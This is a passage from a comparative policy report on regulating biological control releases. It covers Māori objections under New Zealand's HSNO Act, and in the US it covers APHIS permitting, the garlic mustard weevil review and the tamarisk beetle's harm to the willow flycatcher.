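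The replies also come from a narrow group. Of 51 recorded Māori submissions on formal applications, 26 came from Ngāi Tahu, the main iwi of the South Island, or one of its hapū (subtribes). Ngāi Tahu created its own committee on the HSNO Act in 2003, after a national controversy over genetic modification. However, Te Rūnanga o Ngāi Tahu (2021), the iwi's governing body, reported that the committee now struggles to interest the iwi's members. An iwi without such a committee has to find someone to read a technical dossier within 30 working days.

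### Weighing a harm that no test can measure

An objection about relationships sometimes involves a physical change that a committee can identify. In Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research's *Māori Reference Group Report* (2015), a group of Māori specialists accepted that host-range tests gave some assurance about direct attacks on native plants, but the tests did little to address indirect effects. In some regions tradescantia, a weed that carpets the ground, had replaced the native vegetation where īnanga, a small native fish, spawned. Ngāi Tahu had earlier pointed out that kererū, the native pigeon, fed on broom, another target weed.

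A survey of riverbanks could reveal these effects, which tests of a beetle's diet would miss. The group therefore asked applicants to map each weed, describe any benefits it had for native species and explain how restoration plans would replace those benefits. It also asked them to discuss or model each agent's wider effects on the food web, which it linked to the minimum standards on displacing native species and damaging natural habitats. An objection that begins with whakapapa can therefore become evidence under the minimum standards, which economic benefits cannot override.

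An objection based only on mauri is harder to assess. The EPA considers effects on Māori culture as one of five categories, alongside the environment, public health, the economy, and people and communities. The minimum standards do not mention spiritual harm, so in most cases the committee can only weigh it against the benefits under section 38. The evidence has to come from the people who have the relationship. The committee can ask them how the release would affect their duties as guardians and whether any safeguard would help, but it cannot test their answers by experiment.

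The weed may also be damaging mauri already, so a committee could accept that a foreign beetle would do spiritual harm and still conclude that leaving the weed alone would do more. Kirkpatrick thinks the guardians should judge this trade-off, and they disagree about it. Under the Act, the committee makes the final judgment.

The committee also has to make a single decision for the whole country, because a full release cannot be limited to particular regions. Guardianship is local, though, and priorities differ from place to place. The reference group noted, for example, that Waikato iwi might care more than people elsewhere about tradescantia as a spawning ground.

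In 2020 the EPA published a framework to help decision-makers understand and handle mātauranga, or Māori knowledge, when people offer it as evidence. The framework compares mātauranga and Western science to the two hulls of a canoe. A committee following it should not dismiss an observation merely because it came from outside a laboratory, but must still decide how much weight to give the observation.

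### Two wasps, two kinds of approval

The samurai wasp lays its eggs in the eggs of the brown marmorated stink bug, a crop pest that New Zealand wants to keep out. Industry applied for permission to use the wasp before the pest had established. *Assessing the biosafety of the Samurai wasp as a biocontrol agent* reports a laboratory study by Plant & Food Research, a government research institute, which found that some native stink bugs were also possible hosts.

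Ngā Pōtiki, a tribal group from the Bay of Plenty, opposed the application. According to the *Transcript of Nga Potiki submission to hearing*, the wasp could eradicate native species, and the committee had to decide when such a trade-off was justified. The group wanted people to explore other methods before "embarking on a course that cannot be undone".

The EPA approved the wasp in August 2018, but only for conditional release. According to its announcement on Scoop, the wasp may be released only where officials have detected an invasion. Officials must first submit a plan showing how they would meet the conditions. The approval expires after ten years unless the EPA extends it. The EPA thought that limited overlap in habitat would reduce the risk to native stink bugs.

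These conditions meet part of Ngā Pōtiki's objection, because New Zealand will not take the risk unless the pest arrives. The wasp still could not be recalled once it had established. It is also unclear how much the objection influenced the conditions. Only 3 of the 69 submissions came from identifiably Māori submitters, and the applicants had already proposed the wasp as a precaution against an invasion.

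The evidence is clearer that a submission can change the testing. After a submitter asked for more host-range tests on a rust fungus for Chilean needle grass, the EPA twice extended the time limit on the fungus's approval, partly because of that request. Researchers completed the tests before the EPA approved the fungus again, according to Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research's *Application to release the Chilean needle grass rust*. It is not clear whether the submitter was Māori.

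Objections had less visible effect on the decision about *Eadya daenerys*, an Australian wasp that attacks the eucalyptus tortoise beetle. Scion applied to release the wasp in September 2018. Ngāi Tahu made a written submission and spoke at the hearing. Kirkpatrick lists Ngāi Tahu among the submitters who distrusted tentative phrases in applications, such as "highly unlikely", and who called for monitoring after release. Scoop's *New biocontrol approved in beetle battle* reports that the committee approved the wasp in 2019. Kirkpatrick's table of applications names nobody to monitor it.

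The dispute over wording is hard to resolve because host tests cannot give certainty. "Highly unlikely" is therefore accurate, but Māori submitters told applicants that such phrases made the science look like guesswork. Monitoring would have been easier to provide, although the committee cannot require it as part of a full release.

Scion collected a few larvae of native *Allocharis* beetles for its *Eadya* host tests, with permission from iwi and the Department of Conservation. But the Act did not require any iwi's consent to release the wasp, which might spread across the country.

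The EPA has also made a decision that suited Ngāi Tahu. It declined to approve the predatory bug *Macrolophus pygmaeus*, whose host testing the iwi had criticised. Kirkpatrick's table lists no New Zealand host testing for that application. The EPA could have refused it for lack of evidence even without the iwi's criticism, and 33 other people or groups also made submissions.

### Complaints about consultation

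Māori respondents often complain that applicants consult them too late. By the time an applicant circulates a proposal, scientists have usually chosen biological control as the method, selected an agent and tested it. Some respondents said this made them feel like spectators. They wanted to help choose the target weeds and the native species used in testing. The National Biocontrol Collective, which comprises councils and the Department of Conservation and funds most weed programmes, has accepted that it should involve Māori earlier.

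Manaaki Whenua Landcare Research's *Application to release Sydney golden wattle gall wasp*, which proposed using the wasp to control an Australian shrub, argued that overseas evidence made further tests on New Zealand plants unnecessary. Since 1982, the wasp had attacked only its target in South Africa and, occasionally, the target's nearest relative. This is strong evidence about the wasp's diet, but people concerned about a particular taonga species may still want that species tested.

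Consultation also requires time and money from iwi. Many agencies besides the EPA ask for their views, and some iwi told applicants that they could not afford to take part. Applicants have sometimes treated silence as approval, though a group that lacks the money to respond may still object. Some applicants have paid for responses. Iwi have also suggested that applicants fund an independent reviewer chosen by iwi. This would be fairer, but it would add to costs that are already a problem for small industries.

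Regulators and scientists have a more favourable view of the process. The regulator's 2010 review, as summarised by Scion, concluded that it thoroughly considered risks to culture. When the EPA approved two agents for Darwin's barberry in 2025, a senior official told Rural News Group that the decision followed engagement with mana whenua, the iwi or hapū with customary authority over an area. But Kirkpatrick found that applicants had usually held local discussions with Māori only in their own region or around the first release site, even when they expected the agent to spread across the country.

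### Auckland's local veto

Auckland Council now gives mana whenua more power than the HSNO Act does. Between 2021 and 2023, the council interviewed representatives of 18 of the region's 19 recognised mana whenua groups. Many knew little about biological control and disliked the idea, but they generally disliked herbicides too. None of the representatives ruled out their iwi supporting releases in future.

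The council now consults the mana whenua of a proposed release area and goes ahead only if they do not object. Several releases have proceeded with their agreement, and the council has halted others that they opposed.

This veto covers only the council's own releases. The EPA's approval remains valid, so other people may distribute a fully released insect, and the insect could also fly in from the next district. To protect its land reliably, an iwi would need the power to stop the national release, but it could then block an agent that other iwi wanted, as a single state can in Australia.

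### Wai 262 and the 2026 bill

The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty, criticised part of this regime in 2011. In its report on the Wai 262 claim, about native species and Māori knowledge, the Tribunal found that law and policy on genetically modified organisms "does not sufficiently protect the interests of mana whenua" in mātauranga or in the genetic and biological resources of taonga species.

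The finding does not directly cover ordinary biological control agents. Moving genes between species can raise objections about whakapapa that do not apply to an unmodified beetle. But the same Act governs both kinds of release and imposes the same duty to take Māori interests into account, so a committee can give those interests little weight in either case. Section 6(d) still used that wording in April 2025, 14 years after the report.

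That month, Parliament voted down the Treaty Principles Bill. The bill would have put new definitions of the Treaty principles into law, which could have changed what section 8 of the HSNO Act requires. The Māori Law Review (2025) described "uncertainty and change" around the similar Treaty clause in the Resource Management Act, the country's main planning law.

The May 2026 bill to amend the HSNO Act could affect Māori objectors without changing the Act's Treaty clauses. In its disclosure statement for the bill, the Ministry for the Environment said officials had done no formal Treaty impact assessment "due to timing constraints". They consulted Ngāi Tahu's HSNO committee but not the wider public, and expected no conflict with Treaty principles and no disproportionate effect on Māori.

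That expectation may be wrong. The bill would require a hearing only if one would help with the decision, so an iwi could lose its present right to insist on a hearing. The bill would also create a simpler route from conditional release to release without controls for organisms that meet specified criteria. If the samurai wasp qualified, the conditions that partly answered Ngā Pōtiki's objection could be removed.

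## United States: federal permits, expert review and environmental law

The United States has no equivalent to New Zealand's single Act, which covers every new agent and lets the regulator refuse one whose harms outweigh its benefits. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) controls releases under a statute meant to keep out plant pests, and must also comply with separate laws on endangered species and environmental assessment. Objectors can send comments and sue if APHIS breaks these laws, but they have no right to a hearing on whether a release is worthwhile.

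### A power that came from plant-pest law

By 1990 the United States had released 130 species to control weeds, more than any other country, according to McFadyen. It regulated them under the Plant Quarantine Act of 1912 and the Federal Plant Pest Act of 1957, which required a permit to import a plant pest or move it between states. Officials treated weed-eating insects as potential pests because they feed on plants.

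The Plant Protection Act of 2000 replaced these laws and explicitly lets the Agriculture Department regulate any biological control agent, defined as an "enemy, antagonist, or competitor" used against a plant pest or noxious weed. A researcher needs permits to import an agent into quarantine, move it across state lines and release it. However, APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group for Biological Control Agents of Weeds Manual* (2025) notes that this authority depends on the risk an agent poses as a plant pest.

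The Act also describes biological control as often "a desirable, low-risk means" of controlling pests and weeds, and directs the department to facilitate it whenever feasible. APHIS therefore promotes biological control as well as regulating it, by distributing approved agents and funding research on new ones.

Microbial agents fall partly outside this system. Jack Coulson gives the history in *Weed Biocontrol* (Isaacson and Brookes, 1999), a set of papers from a 1997 symposium. Federal pesticide law classifies biological control agents as pesticides, which puts them under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1980 the EPA exempted insects and other larger agents because the Agriculture Department already regulated them, but it kept its power over microbes. APHIS had nevertheless been regulating microbes used for classical control, and in 1997 the two agencies were still discussing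 which should regulate them.

Agents that attack insects are another awkward case. Officials once called them "indirect plant pests", and in the 1990s APHIS proposed to stop issuing permits for them. It still reviews some, and in 2026 it invited comments on the wasp that attacks the cactus moth and on another that attacks a pest of coral trees. A predator released only to eat mosquitoes would not fit the Act's definition, because a mosquito is neither a plant pest nor a weed.

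These gaps also affect environmental review. Robert Pizel explains in the same volume that federal law requires universities and states to assess environmental effects only when a federal agency controls what they are doing. If APHIS decides it has no power over an insect, a university could release that insect without any federal environmental assessment.

### The expert reviewers

APHIS relies on the Technical Advisory Group (TAG) to review new biological control agents for weeds. The Agriculture and Interior departments created the first version of the group in 1957 at researchers' request. The group began exchanging proposals with Canada in 1962 and contacting Mexican officials in 1971, because an insect released in one country could spread to the others. It became part of the APHIS permit process in 1987.

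Thirteen federal agencies can each appoint a member to the group, among them the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. APHIS may add government employees to represent state plant-health officials and the Weed Science Society of America. Canada and Mexico are not full members, but in 1997 the group gave their recommendations the same weight as those of members. The two countries therefore have a more regular say than ISPM 3 requires, but they have no veto.

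TAG reviews each project twice. Before testing begins, it can suggest plants to add to the test list, while adding a species is still fairly easy. After testing, it reviews the petition for release and recommends for or against it. A regional standard from NAPPO, the plant protection organisation for Canada, Mexico and the United States, requires a petition before the first release of any biological control agent for weeds from abroad.

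George Markin reported in *Weed Biocontrol* that the group had reviewed more than 100 petitions since 1983. It returned about half for more work, but at least 90 per cent were eventually approved. The review may therefore have been demanding despite the high approval rate, but these figures do not show whether the extra work made the agents safer.

The Technical Advisory Group only advises APHIS. APHIS usually accepts its recommendations, but the starthistle weevil spent years in quarantine after a favourable recommendation. Members who miss the deadline for reviewing a petition count as not opposing it, just like members who reviewed it and found nothing wrong. Under APHIS's *Technical Advisory Group Charter*, the agency may ask for a new representative after two missed reviews.

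Some of the reviewers are "uninvolved parties", as the manual describes them, but others come from the Agricultural Research Service and the Forest Service, which both help to develop agents. Conservation groups and growers' associations cannot have a seat. APHIS considers the review group exempt from the law that makes most federal advisory committees meet in public, because its members are government officials.

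### The garlic mustard weevil, from petition to permit

Garlic mustard is a European plant that now dominates the floor of many American forests. It has spread to at least 37 states since botanists first recorded it on Long Island in 1868. Pulling it by hand can cost from $100 to $5,700 an acre. The proposed agent was a weevil, *Ceutorhynchus scrobicollis*, whose larvae tunnel through the leaf stalks and the top of the root over winter. In experiments, the weevil reduced the survival of young plants by up to half.

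APHIS's *Environmental release of Ceutorhynchus scrobicollis* (2025), the environmental assessment for the weevil, dates most of the steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Researchers submit a petition |
| 22 February 2017 | TAG recommends release |
| June 2018 | Canada approves its own release |
| 30 May 2019 | APHIS sends the Fish and Wildlife Service an assessment of the risk to endangered species |
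| October 2022 and February 2023 | APHIS sends revised versions |
| 18 September 2023 | The Service agrees with APHIS's conclusions |
| 29 May to 16 August 2024 | APHIS takes comments from tribes |
| July 2025 | APHIS completes the environmental assessment |
| Early 2026 | APHIS publishes a finding of no significant impact and starts to review permit applications |

The researchers tested 116 kinds of plant, 85 of them from the cabbage family, to which garlic mustard belongs. Female weevils confined with cut pieces of these relatives laid eggs on nearly half of them. In a no-choice test of larval development, only five of 50 relatives produced adult weevils. One of the five was a commercial cabbage, which produced a single adult.

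APHIS accepted the researchers' view that the cabbage result was a laboratory artefact. The weevil did not attack cabbage when it had a choice of plants, and nobody had reported it as a cabbage pest in Europe. The starthistle weevil's no-choice tests had been interpreted less generously.

Watercress needed more testing because wild plants in dry soil had supported the weevil. Researchers in Switzerland and Minnesota tested commercial varieties in both dry and waterlogged soil, and no adult weevils emerged in either soil.

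### Endangered plants

The Endangered Species Act requires APHIS to ensure that a release is unlikely to jeopardise a protected species. APHIS must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the Act for land plants and animals. If both agencies agree that a release is not likely to harm any protected species, the consultation ends. Otherwise a longer, formal consultation follows.

Many of garlic mustard's American relatives are rare. The researchers tested nine species that were protected or candidates for protection, and the weevil laid eggs on five. The most worrying was the Tiburon jewelflower, which grows at only two sites on a peninsula north of San Francisco. One adult weevil emerged from a jewelflower in a laboratory test.

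The jewelflower lives on serpentine soil, which is rich in heavy metals, so the researchers ran further tests using that soil. Garlic mustard grew poorly in it, and weevils died at a high rate when they fed on older leaves of jewelflower grown in it. The jewelflower also dies back in summer, when adult weevils still need occasional food. APHIS concluded that the insect could not maintain a population there without garlic mustard, which nobody has recorded in California.

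The researchers could not get seeds to test two of the three protected species in the genus *Leavenworthia*, and the seeds of a substitute species would not germinate. APHIS relied on differences in habitat and climate instead. Its reasoning is plausible, but the case shows that APHIS will approve an agent without direct evidence on every protected plant at risk.

This consultation took more than four years, about half the time between TAG's recommendation and the environmental assessment. The dates do not show how much of the delay came from the Service's review or from APHIS's revisions. Meanwhile, Canada released the weevil in Ontario, which borders several states that have garlic mustard. If the weevil establishes there, it could spread into the United States without US approval. Canadian officials had at least taken part in TAG's review, whereas Mexico had no say over the cactus moth.

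### Tribes, states and conditions

APHIS asked 170 tribes in 23 states for comments and records two replies. The Quapaw said the release would not affect their cultural or sacred sites. The Leech Lake Band of Ojibwe in Minnesota asked for more information, met APHIS staff and then sent a letter of support. The meeting seems to have been useful, but it took place eight years after the petition, and the target, the agent and the test plants had been chosen long before. Māori groups in New Zealand have also complained about late consultation.

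An environmental assessment has to compare the proposed action with alternatives. APHIS analysed two, refusing permits and issuing them without special conditions. It dropped a third, issuing permits with special conditions, because nobody had raised a problem that seemed to require conditions.

APHIS acknowledged in the same assessment that attacks on other plants might not be easy to reverse. It treated a release at one site as "equivalent to release over the entire area" where the weevil could survive and find hosts. That is sensible for an insect that can fly or be carried to new sites, but it did not lead APHIS to demand stronger evidence or make monitoring a special condition of the permits. The assessment includes a monitoring plan, but it is unclear whether APHIS could enforce it.

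Anyone releasing the weevils still needed a permit after the finding of no significant impact. APHIS must consult the affected states about each permit application, which gives them some influence over where releases happen. For example, in *Request for Comments*, Michigan's agriculture department (MDARD) sought public views on two weevils that attack spotted knapweed. The state had approved releases of one but allowed the other only for research in very limited areas. Insects released in a neighbouring state can still spread into a state that has refused them.

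### Comments, lawsuits and no hearing

The assessment's main text mentions no public comment period for the garlic mustard weevil. The public record is fuller for the knotweed psyllid, a sap-sucking insect. According to APHIS's *Notice of Availability of a Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment* (2026), the agency approved two strains in November 2020, after taking comments on an assessment published in May 2019. In June 2021 researchers asked to release a third strain, from Murakami in Japan, which they thought was better suited to the American climate.

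APHIS opened the new assessment for comment on 10 February 2023. By the 13 March deadline it had received nine comments, all in favour. One suggested a gradual release with monitoring, which APHIS was already planning. Opposition cannot explain why APHIS did not announce its approval until June 2026.

An objection has little chance of changing anything unless it is specific. In one 2017 case, the only commenter opposed releasing insects in general, and APHIS went ahead after finding no "specific or substantive issues" in the comment. In another, a comment questioned how well a weevil would control yellow toadflax. APHIS answered at length in an appendix before approving the weevil.

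After an advisory group recommends a petition, APHIS also posts it for 30 days for public comment before the environmental assessment. It reviews the comments but does not reply to each one.

Someone who still objects can sue. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it. Pizel stresses that the Act is procedural. If APHIS has followed the procedure, a court cannot use NEPA to overturn its decision, even if the release will damage the environment. If APHIS has not followed it, the court usually makes the agency redo the analysis.

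The Endangered Species Act is stronger because it limits what an agency can decide, but a claim under it can also lead to more procedure. After environmentalists sued over the saltcedar beetle, a court ordered APHIS to propose conservation measures for an endangered bird, take public comments on them and assess their effects, according to APHIS's *Availability of an Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2019).

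Safflower growers who believe that a weevil will eat their crop, for example, can send an entomologist's report to APHIS, but by then the agency has already proposed to approve the weevil. If APHIS gives a reasonable answer, a judge is unlikely to decide that the growers' expert was right. In New Zealand, the growers could demand a hearing, bring their own entomologist and have a committee decide whose evidence was better. However, objectors there can appeal only on a question of law, while American growers can challenge an inadequate study in court. Neither country's court would decide for itself whether to release the weevil.

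### Why nobody has to weigh the benefits against the harms

APHIS must satisfy three main statutes, each with a different purpose.

| Law | What APHIS has to consider | When it prevents a release |
|---|---|---|
| Plant Protection Act | Whether the agent is a risk to plants | When APHIS refuses a permit |
| Endangered Species Act | Whether the release would jeopardise protected species or damage their critical habitat | When APHIS cannot ensure that it is unlikely to |
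| NEPA | The environmental effects and the alternatives | Until APHIS has done the analysis |

None of these laws requires APHIS to find that the benefits of a release exceed its harms. APHIS could reject an agent that threatened one endangered thistle, even if it would save ranchers $200 million a year. It could also approve a harmless agent that turned out to be ineffective, which is a realistic prospect because most weed biocontrol programmes do not succeed.

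Benefits enter the process informally. The TAG charter on APHIS's website lists comparing an agent's risks "with expected benefits" among members' duties, although the 2025 manual omits those words from its description of the same duty. Environmental assessments also describe the harm the weed does. But unlike the committee in New Zealand, no US official has to weigh the risks against the benefits and explain the result.

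The burden of proof also shifts as an application proceeds. At first it falls on the researchers, who have to persuade TAG and APHIS that the agent is safe enough. Pizel quoted the ecologist Svata Louda and her colleagues, who argued in 1997 that this responsibility "must reside with the advocate of introduction". During the endangered species review, APHIS has to justify the release, so serious doubt should count against it. Under NEPA, APHIS has to explain its analysis, but no particular level of risk obliges it to refuse. In court, the objector has to prove that APHIS broke the law.

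Researchers can still influence the review of an agent after they have finished the work required of them. Staff from the University of Minnesota and CABI, which had both tested the garlic mustard weevil, helped prepare the environmental assessment. They knew the insect better than anyone at APHIS, but they had invested years of work in getting it approved.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

For decades, APHIS followed government-wide NEPA regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality and its own procedures. On 25 February 2025, the Council issued a rule rescinding its regulations. On 3 July, USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), an interim rule, replaced the separate procedures of APHIS and other USDA agencies with a single set. The final version, USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026), took effect on 3 April 2026 with "certain substantive changes".

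Huffman, Ansari and Leger Fernandez (2025), three Democratic members of Congress, called the interim rule a "sweeping and dangerous rollback" of public participation. One change they might have had in mind is that the department no longer has to publish a draft environmental impact statement, the longest kind of NEPA study (PolicyRisk, *USDA Rewrites Environmental Review Rules in the Great NEPA Reset*). This change will rarely affect biological control, because almost all releases get the shorter environmental assessment.

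The loss of APHIS's own procedures could matter more. They normally required an environmental assessment before a permit to release a non-native species, according to Pizel (1997). The department now keeps a single list of categorical exclusions, the types of action that normally need no assessment, and any of its agencies can use them, according to WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026). An exclusion written for another agency might therefore cover some releases in future. So far APHIS has kept assessing new agents. It completed the garlic mustard assessment under the department's regulations and the Murakami psyllid assessment under the old rules, because the psyllid review had begun years earlier.

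The Supreme Court has also made NEPA lawsuits harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a May 2025 decision about a railway in Utah, it told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how widely and deeply to study environmental effects. It held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law lists the decision among the department's reasons for its new rules.

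APHIS will probably still have to consider an insect's spread into another state, because that spread is an effect of the release itself. But the decision will make it harder to challenge an assessment for lacking detail, for instance about birds that nest in the target weed. An assessment without enough detail could miss that kind of indirect harm.

APHIS has taken a narrower view of its powers over genetically engineered plants. In July 2025 it stopped preparing NEPA analyses for petitions to deregulate them. Its reason, quoted by the Penn State Center for Agricultural and Shale Law (2025), is that the Plant Protection Act gives it no power to consider environmental harm once it has found that a plant poses no greater pest risk than a comparable one. APHIS has not applied this argument to weed biocontrol agents, which still need a permit. If it did, an insect might go without environmental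 review because it ate only its target weed.

Faster NEPA reviews may not make approvals much faster. In 2023 Congress limited most environmental assessments to 75 pages and one year. The garlic mustard assessment met the page limit, with 43 pages before its references. But more than six and a half years had passed between TAG's recommendation and the Fish and Wildlife Service's agreement, and a deadline for the environmental assessment would not have shortened that wait.

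## The tamarisk leaf beetle and the permits withdrawn in 2010

In June 2010 APHIS cancelled its permits for releasing *Diorhabda* beetles, which it had approved to control saltcedar, an invasive tree also called tamarisk. The beetles were stripping the leaves from trees where the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher was nesting. They attacked only saltcedar, as intended, so the harm to the bird was indirect. Cancelling the permits stopped further authorised releases, but the beetles already in the wild kept spreading through the bird's range.

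### The tree, the beetle and the bird

People brought saltcedar from Asia to North America in the 1800s for ornament, windbreaks and erosion control. By 2005 it probably covered about 600,000 hectares, mainly along western rivers, according to APHIS's environmental assessment *Program for Biological Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix spp.) in Thirteen States* (2005). It can crowd out willows and cottonwoods, leaves salt on the soil, and burns easily. In one Wyoming county, killing it with herbicide cost an estimated $2,500 a hectare.

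The beetle comes from central Asia and is about 6 mm long. Adults and larvae eat saltcedar leaves. Over ten years, researchers tested it on 58 other plant species. Between 55 and 67 per cent of larvae reached adulthood on saltcedar, compared with 1.6 per cent on *Frankenia*, a related group of native plants. Larvae matured on only one other plant, which grows in Asia but not in North America. The Technical Advisory Group recommended release in 1994, and again in 2000 after more tests on *Frankenia*.

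The flycatcher is a small migratory bird that nests in dense vegetation beside rivers in the Southwest. Dams, groundwater pumping and cattle destroyed most of the native thickets it once used, and it began to nest in saltcedar as well. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, put the known population at about 1,300 pairs in its press release *Agriculture Department Forced to Re-examine Tamarisk Leaf-eating Beetle Program* (2009). APHIS's *Southwestern Willow Flycatcher Conservation Program* (2019) reports that 44 per cent of known territories are in mostly native vegetation and about half are in a mixture of native and introduced plants, chiefly saltcedar.

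### Two barriers between the beetles and the birds

Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture began studying biological control of saltcedar in 1986 and planned their first release for June 1995. In March 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the flycatcher as endangered, so the department had to consult the Service before releasing anything.

*Center for Biological Diversity et al v. Vilsack et al*, a 2017 order from the US District Court for the District of Nevada, recounts that consultation. In 1997 the department proposed to keep the beetles at least 200 miles (320 km) from any saltcedar where flycatchers nested, and to use no sites in Arizona or southern Nevada. Researchers would hold the beetles in field cages for a year, then watch them in the open for two or three years before any general release. The Service agreed in December 1998 that this plan was unlikely to harm the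 bird.

APHIS issued permits for ten cage sites in six states, and researchers made the first open releases in May 2001. Most of the beetles came from Fukang in China, but those at Delta, Utah, came from Kazakhstan.

APHIS also expected day length to keep the beetles in the north. Most Fukang beetles breed only when days last more than 15 hours. When days are shorter than 14.5 hours, most stop breeding and enter diapause, the dormant state in which they survive winter. South of latitude 38° north, APHIS reasoned, the beetles would go dormant in summer before laying eggs, and many would die. Flycatchers nested in saltcedar only farther south. (The court's order puts both limits at 37°.)

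This second barrier depended on which beetles people released. Researchers at sites in Texas and New Mexico were already testing beetles from Crete because those beetles were better suited to southern conditions.

In 2005 APHIS began a programme to release Fukang beetles in 13 western and midwestern states. It eventually set up 48 nursery sites, where land managers could collect the offspring of the released beetles and spread them. The Fish and Wildlife Service had warned that the beetles might spread faster than predicted and had asked for a contingency plan. APHIS planned to treat release sites with insecticide if it saw signs of harm. The Service then approved the programme without a formal consultation, accepting that landowners and managers would be solely responsible for dealing with any unexpected damage outside the nurseries.

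APHIS treated a release at one site as a release everywhere the agent could survive, as it later did for the garlic mustard weevil. It excluded the flycatcher's nesting areas from that territory because of the argument about day length. If that argument was wrong, the beetle might survive in those areas too.

### How both barriers failed

The following table compares what APHIS or its scientists expected with what observers found.

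| | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance spread | 100 m in two years; 2.5 km in three | 80 km in four years at Lovelock, Nevada; 8 km at Schurz, Nevada |
| Southern limit | 37° or 38° north | Breeding as far south as 32° north, reported in 2009 |
| Time to adapt to shorter days | At least ten years | About two years after release at St George, Utah |
| Death of the trees | Gradual, over 3 to 10 years | Gradual, with rapid regrowth after the trees lost their leaves |

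APHIS already had the Lovelock figure in June 2005 and printed it in the same assessment as the much slower ones. At 2.5 km in three years, beetles would need nearly 400 years to cross a 320 km buffer, compared with 16 years at the Lovelock rate. Lovelock was the fastest site, but the fastest population outside a buffer determines how soon beetles cross it. Dudley, Bean and colleagues, who worked on the programme and defend it, describe similar growth on Nevada's Humboldt River in *Tamarix Biocontrol, an Endangered Bird and Regulatory Dysfunction*. The affected area there grew from 2 to 200 hectares in 2003 and passed 10,000 hectares in 2004.

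Even so, the beetles reached the flycatchers because people moved them. State and local officials in Utah collected some from the Delta site and released them near St George, more than 200 km to the south, to control saltcedar on the Virgin River. At the rate seen at Lovelock, the beetles would have taken more than ten years to spread that far on their own.

Most accounts date the St George release to 2006. The court's order implies an earlier release, and APHIS wrote in June 2005 that people had already spread beetles from Delta throughout Utah, so there may have been several releases. APHIS left Utah out of the 13-state programme because of what had happened there, but it had no practical way to get the beetles back.

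Who was to blame is also disputed. The Center for Biological Diversity claimed that APHIS "orchestrated" the release. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada, a department employee had given a talk on the benefits of the beetles. The two sides disagreed about whether he had explained how to get around the federal rules or simply described them. The court found that the department had not authorised the release and that nothing in the record linked the 13-state programme to the beetles' arrival in the south.

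After that the beetles spread on their own, moving more than 40 km along the Virgin River into northern Arizona by autumn 2008. High Country News reported a further advance of about 32 km in 2010.

The beetles had also begun to tolerate shorter days. At Pueblo, Colorado, Dudley and colleagues found that beetles entered diapause later in the season in 2008 than in 2003. Natural selection would produce this change near the southern limit, because beetles that breed for longer leave more offspring. In its order, the court put more emphasis on the discovery that a different strain, from Crete, could live farther south. The Crete strain cannot explain the Virgin River invasion if the beetles there came from Delta, because the Delta stock was from Kazakhstan.

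### What happened to the nests

Flycatchers arrive in early summer, when the saltcedar is still green, and build their nests. The beetles then emerge and strip the leaves, which exposes the nests to sun, dry air and predators. APHIS notes that the extra heat may kill the embryos.

High Country News reported that 13 of 15 nests in the affected part of the Virgin River failed in 2009, compared with a usual failure rate of 40 to 50 per cent. Dudley and colleagues appear to describe the same nests in their figures for St George, where nine of the ten females nested in places dominated by saltcedar and 13 per cent of nests produced young. In 2010, most of the nine females there nested among native plants, and the success rate rose to 30 per cent. This was encouraging, but a 70 per cent failure rate is still worse than usual, and nine or ten birds are too few to separate the effect of the move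 from ordinary variation between years.

The saltcedar did die slowly, as McFadyen's reassurance about indirect harm assumes. But a leafless tree doesn't shade a nest in June, even if it is green again by the following spring. APHIS's prediction of how quickly the trees would die therefore didn't address the birds' immediate problem, which was the speed of defoliation.

The beetles' effect on the flycatcher population as a whole is less clear. In 2019 APHIS described the expected long-term effects as highly uncertain and dependent on how well native plants establish at each site. By then the beetles had reached flycatcher habitat on the Rio Grande in New Mexico and on the lower Colorado River. In central Arizona, where the birds depend most on saltcedar, APHIS surveys found no beetles in 2017, but they turned up on the Verde River near Cottonwood in summer 2019.

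### What the 2010 memo ended

On 15 June 2010, Alan Dowdy, who directed APHIS's biological control programmes, announced the end of the tamarisk beetle programme in a memo to state officials, *USDA APHIS PPQ Moratorium for Biological Control of Saltcedar (Tamarix species)*. "They don't stay where you put them," he said of the beetles in an interview that the Coeur d'Alene Press carried.

The memo ended the 13-state programme and cancelled every active permit to move the beetles between states or release them. APHIS would issue no new permits for these purposes, or for studies in field cages or in greenhouses outside a containment facility. Laboratories could continue their existing work in containment, and APHIS staff could keep surveying the release sites. Dowdy left open the possibility of restarting the programme if APHIS and the Fish and Wildlife Service resolved the problem with the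 flycatcher.

The largest gap was movement within a state. The Wildlife Management Institute's *Saltcedar, Flycatcher and Saltcedar Leaf Beetle* (2010) pointed out that states with established beetles could keep using them inside their own borders. The St George beetles had never crossed a state line before their release. Dowdy warned that taking beetles into the flycatcher's critical habitat, areas legally designated as essential to the species, might break the Endangered Species Act, but APHIS acknowledged in 2019 that people in some states were still moving beetles.

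Dowdy's memo gives fines of up to $250,000 for unauthorised movement between states, but APHIS's *Moving Tamarisk Leaf Beetles*, a page of advice to landowners, gives a maximum of $1,100 for an individual's first violation without financial gain.

The moratorium had its greatest effect where there were no flycatchers. Dan Bean, who ran an insect-rearing laboratory in Colorado, told the Wildlife Management Institute that 11 of the 13 states were well outside the bird's historical range. Six of the seven states within its range had already released the beetle. Land managers in Montana and in California's Owens Valley dropped plans to use it. In the Owens Valley, the county water department was spending about $300,000 a year on fighting saltcedar with chainsaws and herbicides. Tom Dudley, an ecologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had to dismantle his research cages there,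 although the beetles in them were already dead.

Bean complained that nobody had weighed the costs and benefits of the moratorium, and the same is true of American release decisions in general. There was still a reasonable case for stopping releases everywhere, because APHIS had just learned that it was wrong about both how fast the beetles would spread and how far south they could establish, and each new population would be permanent.

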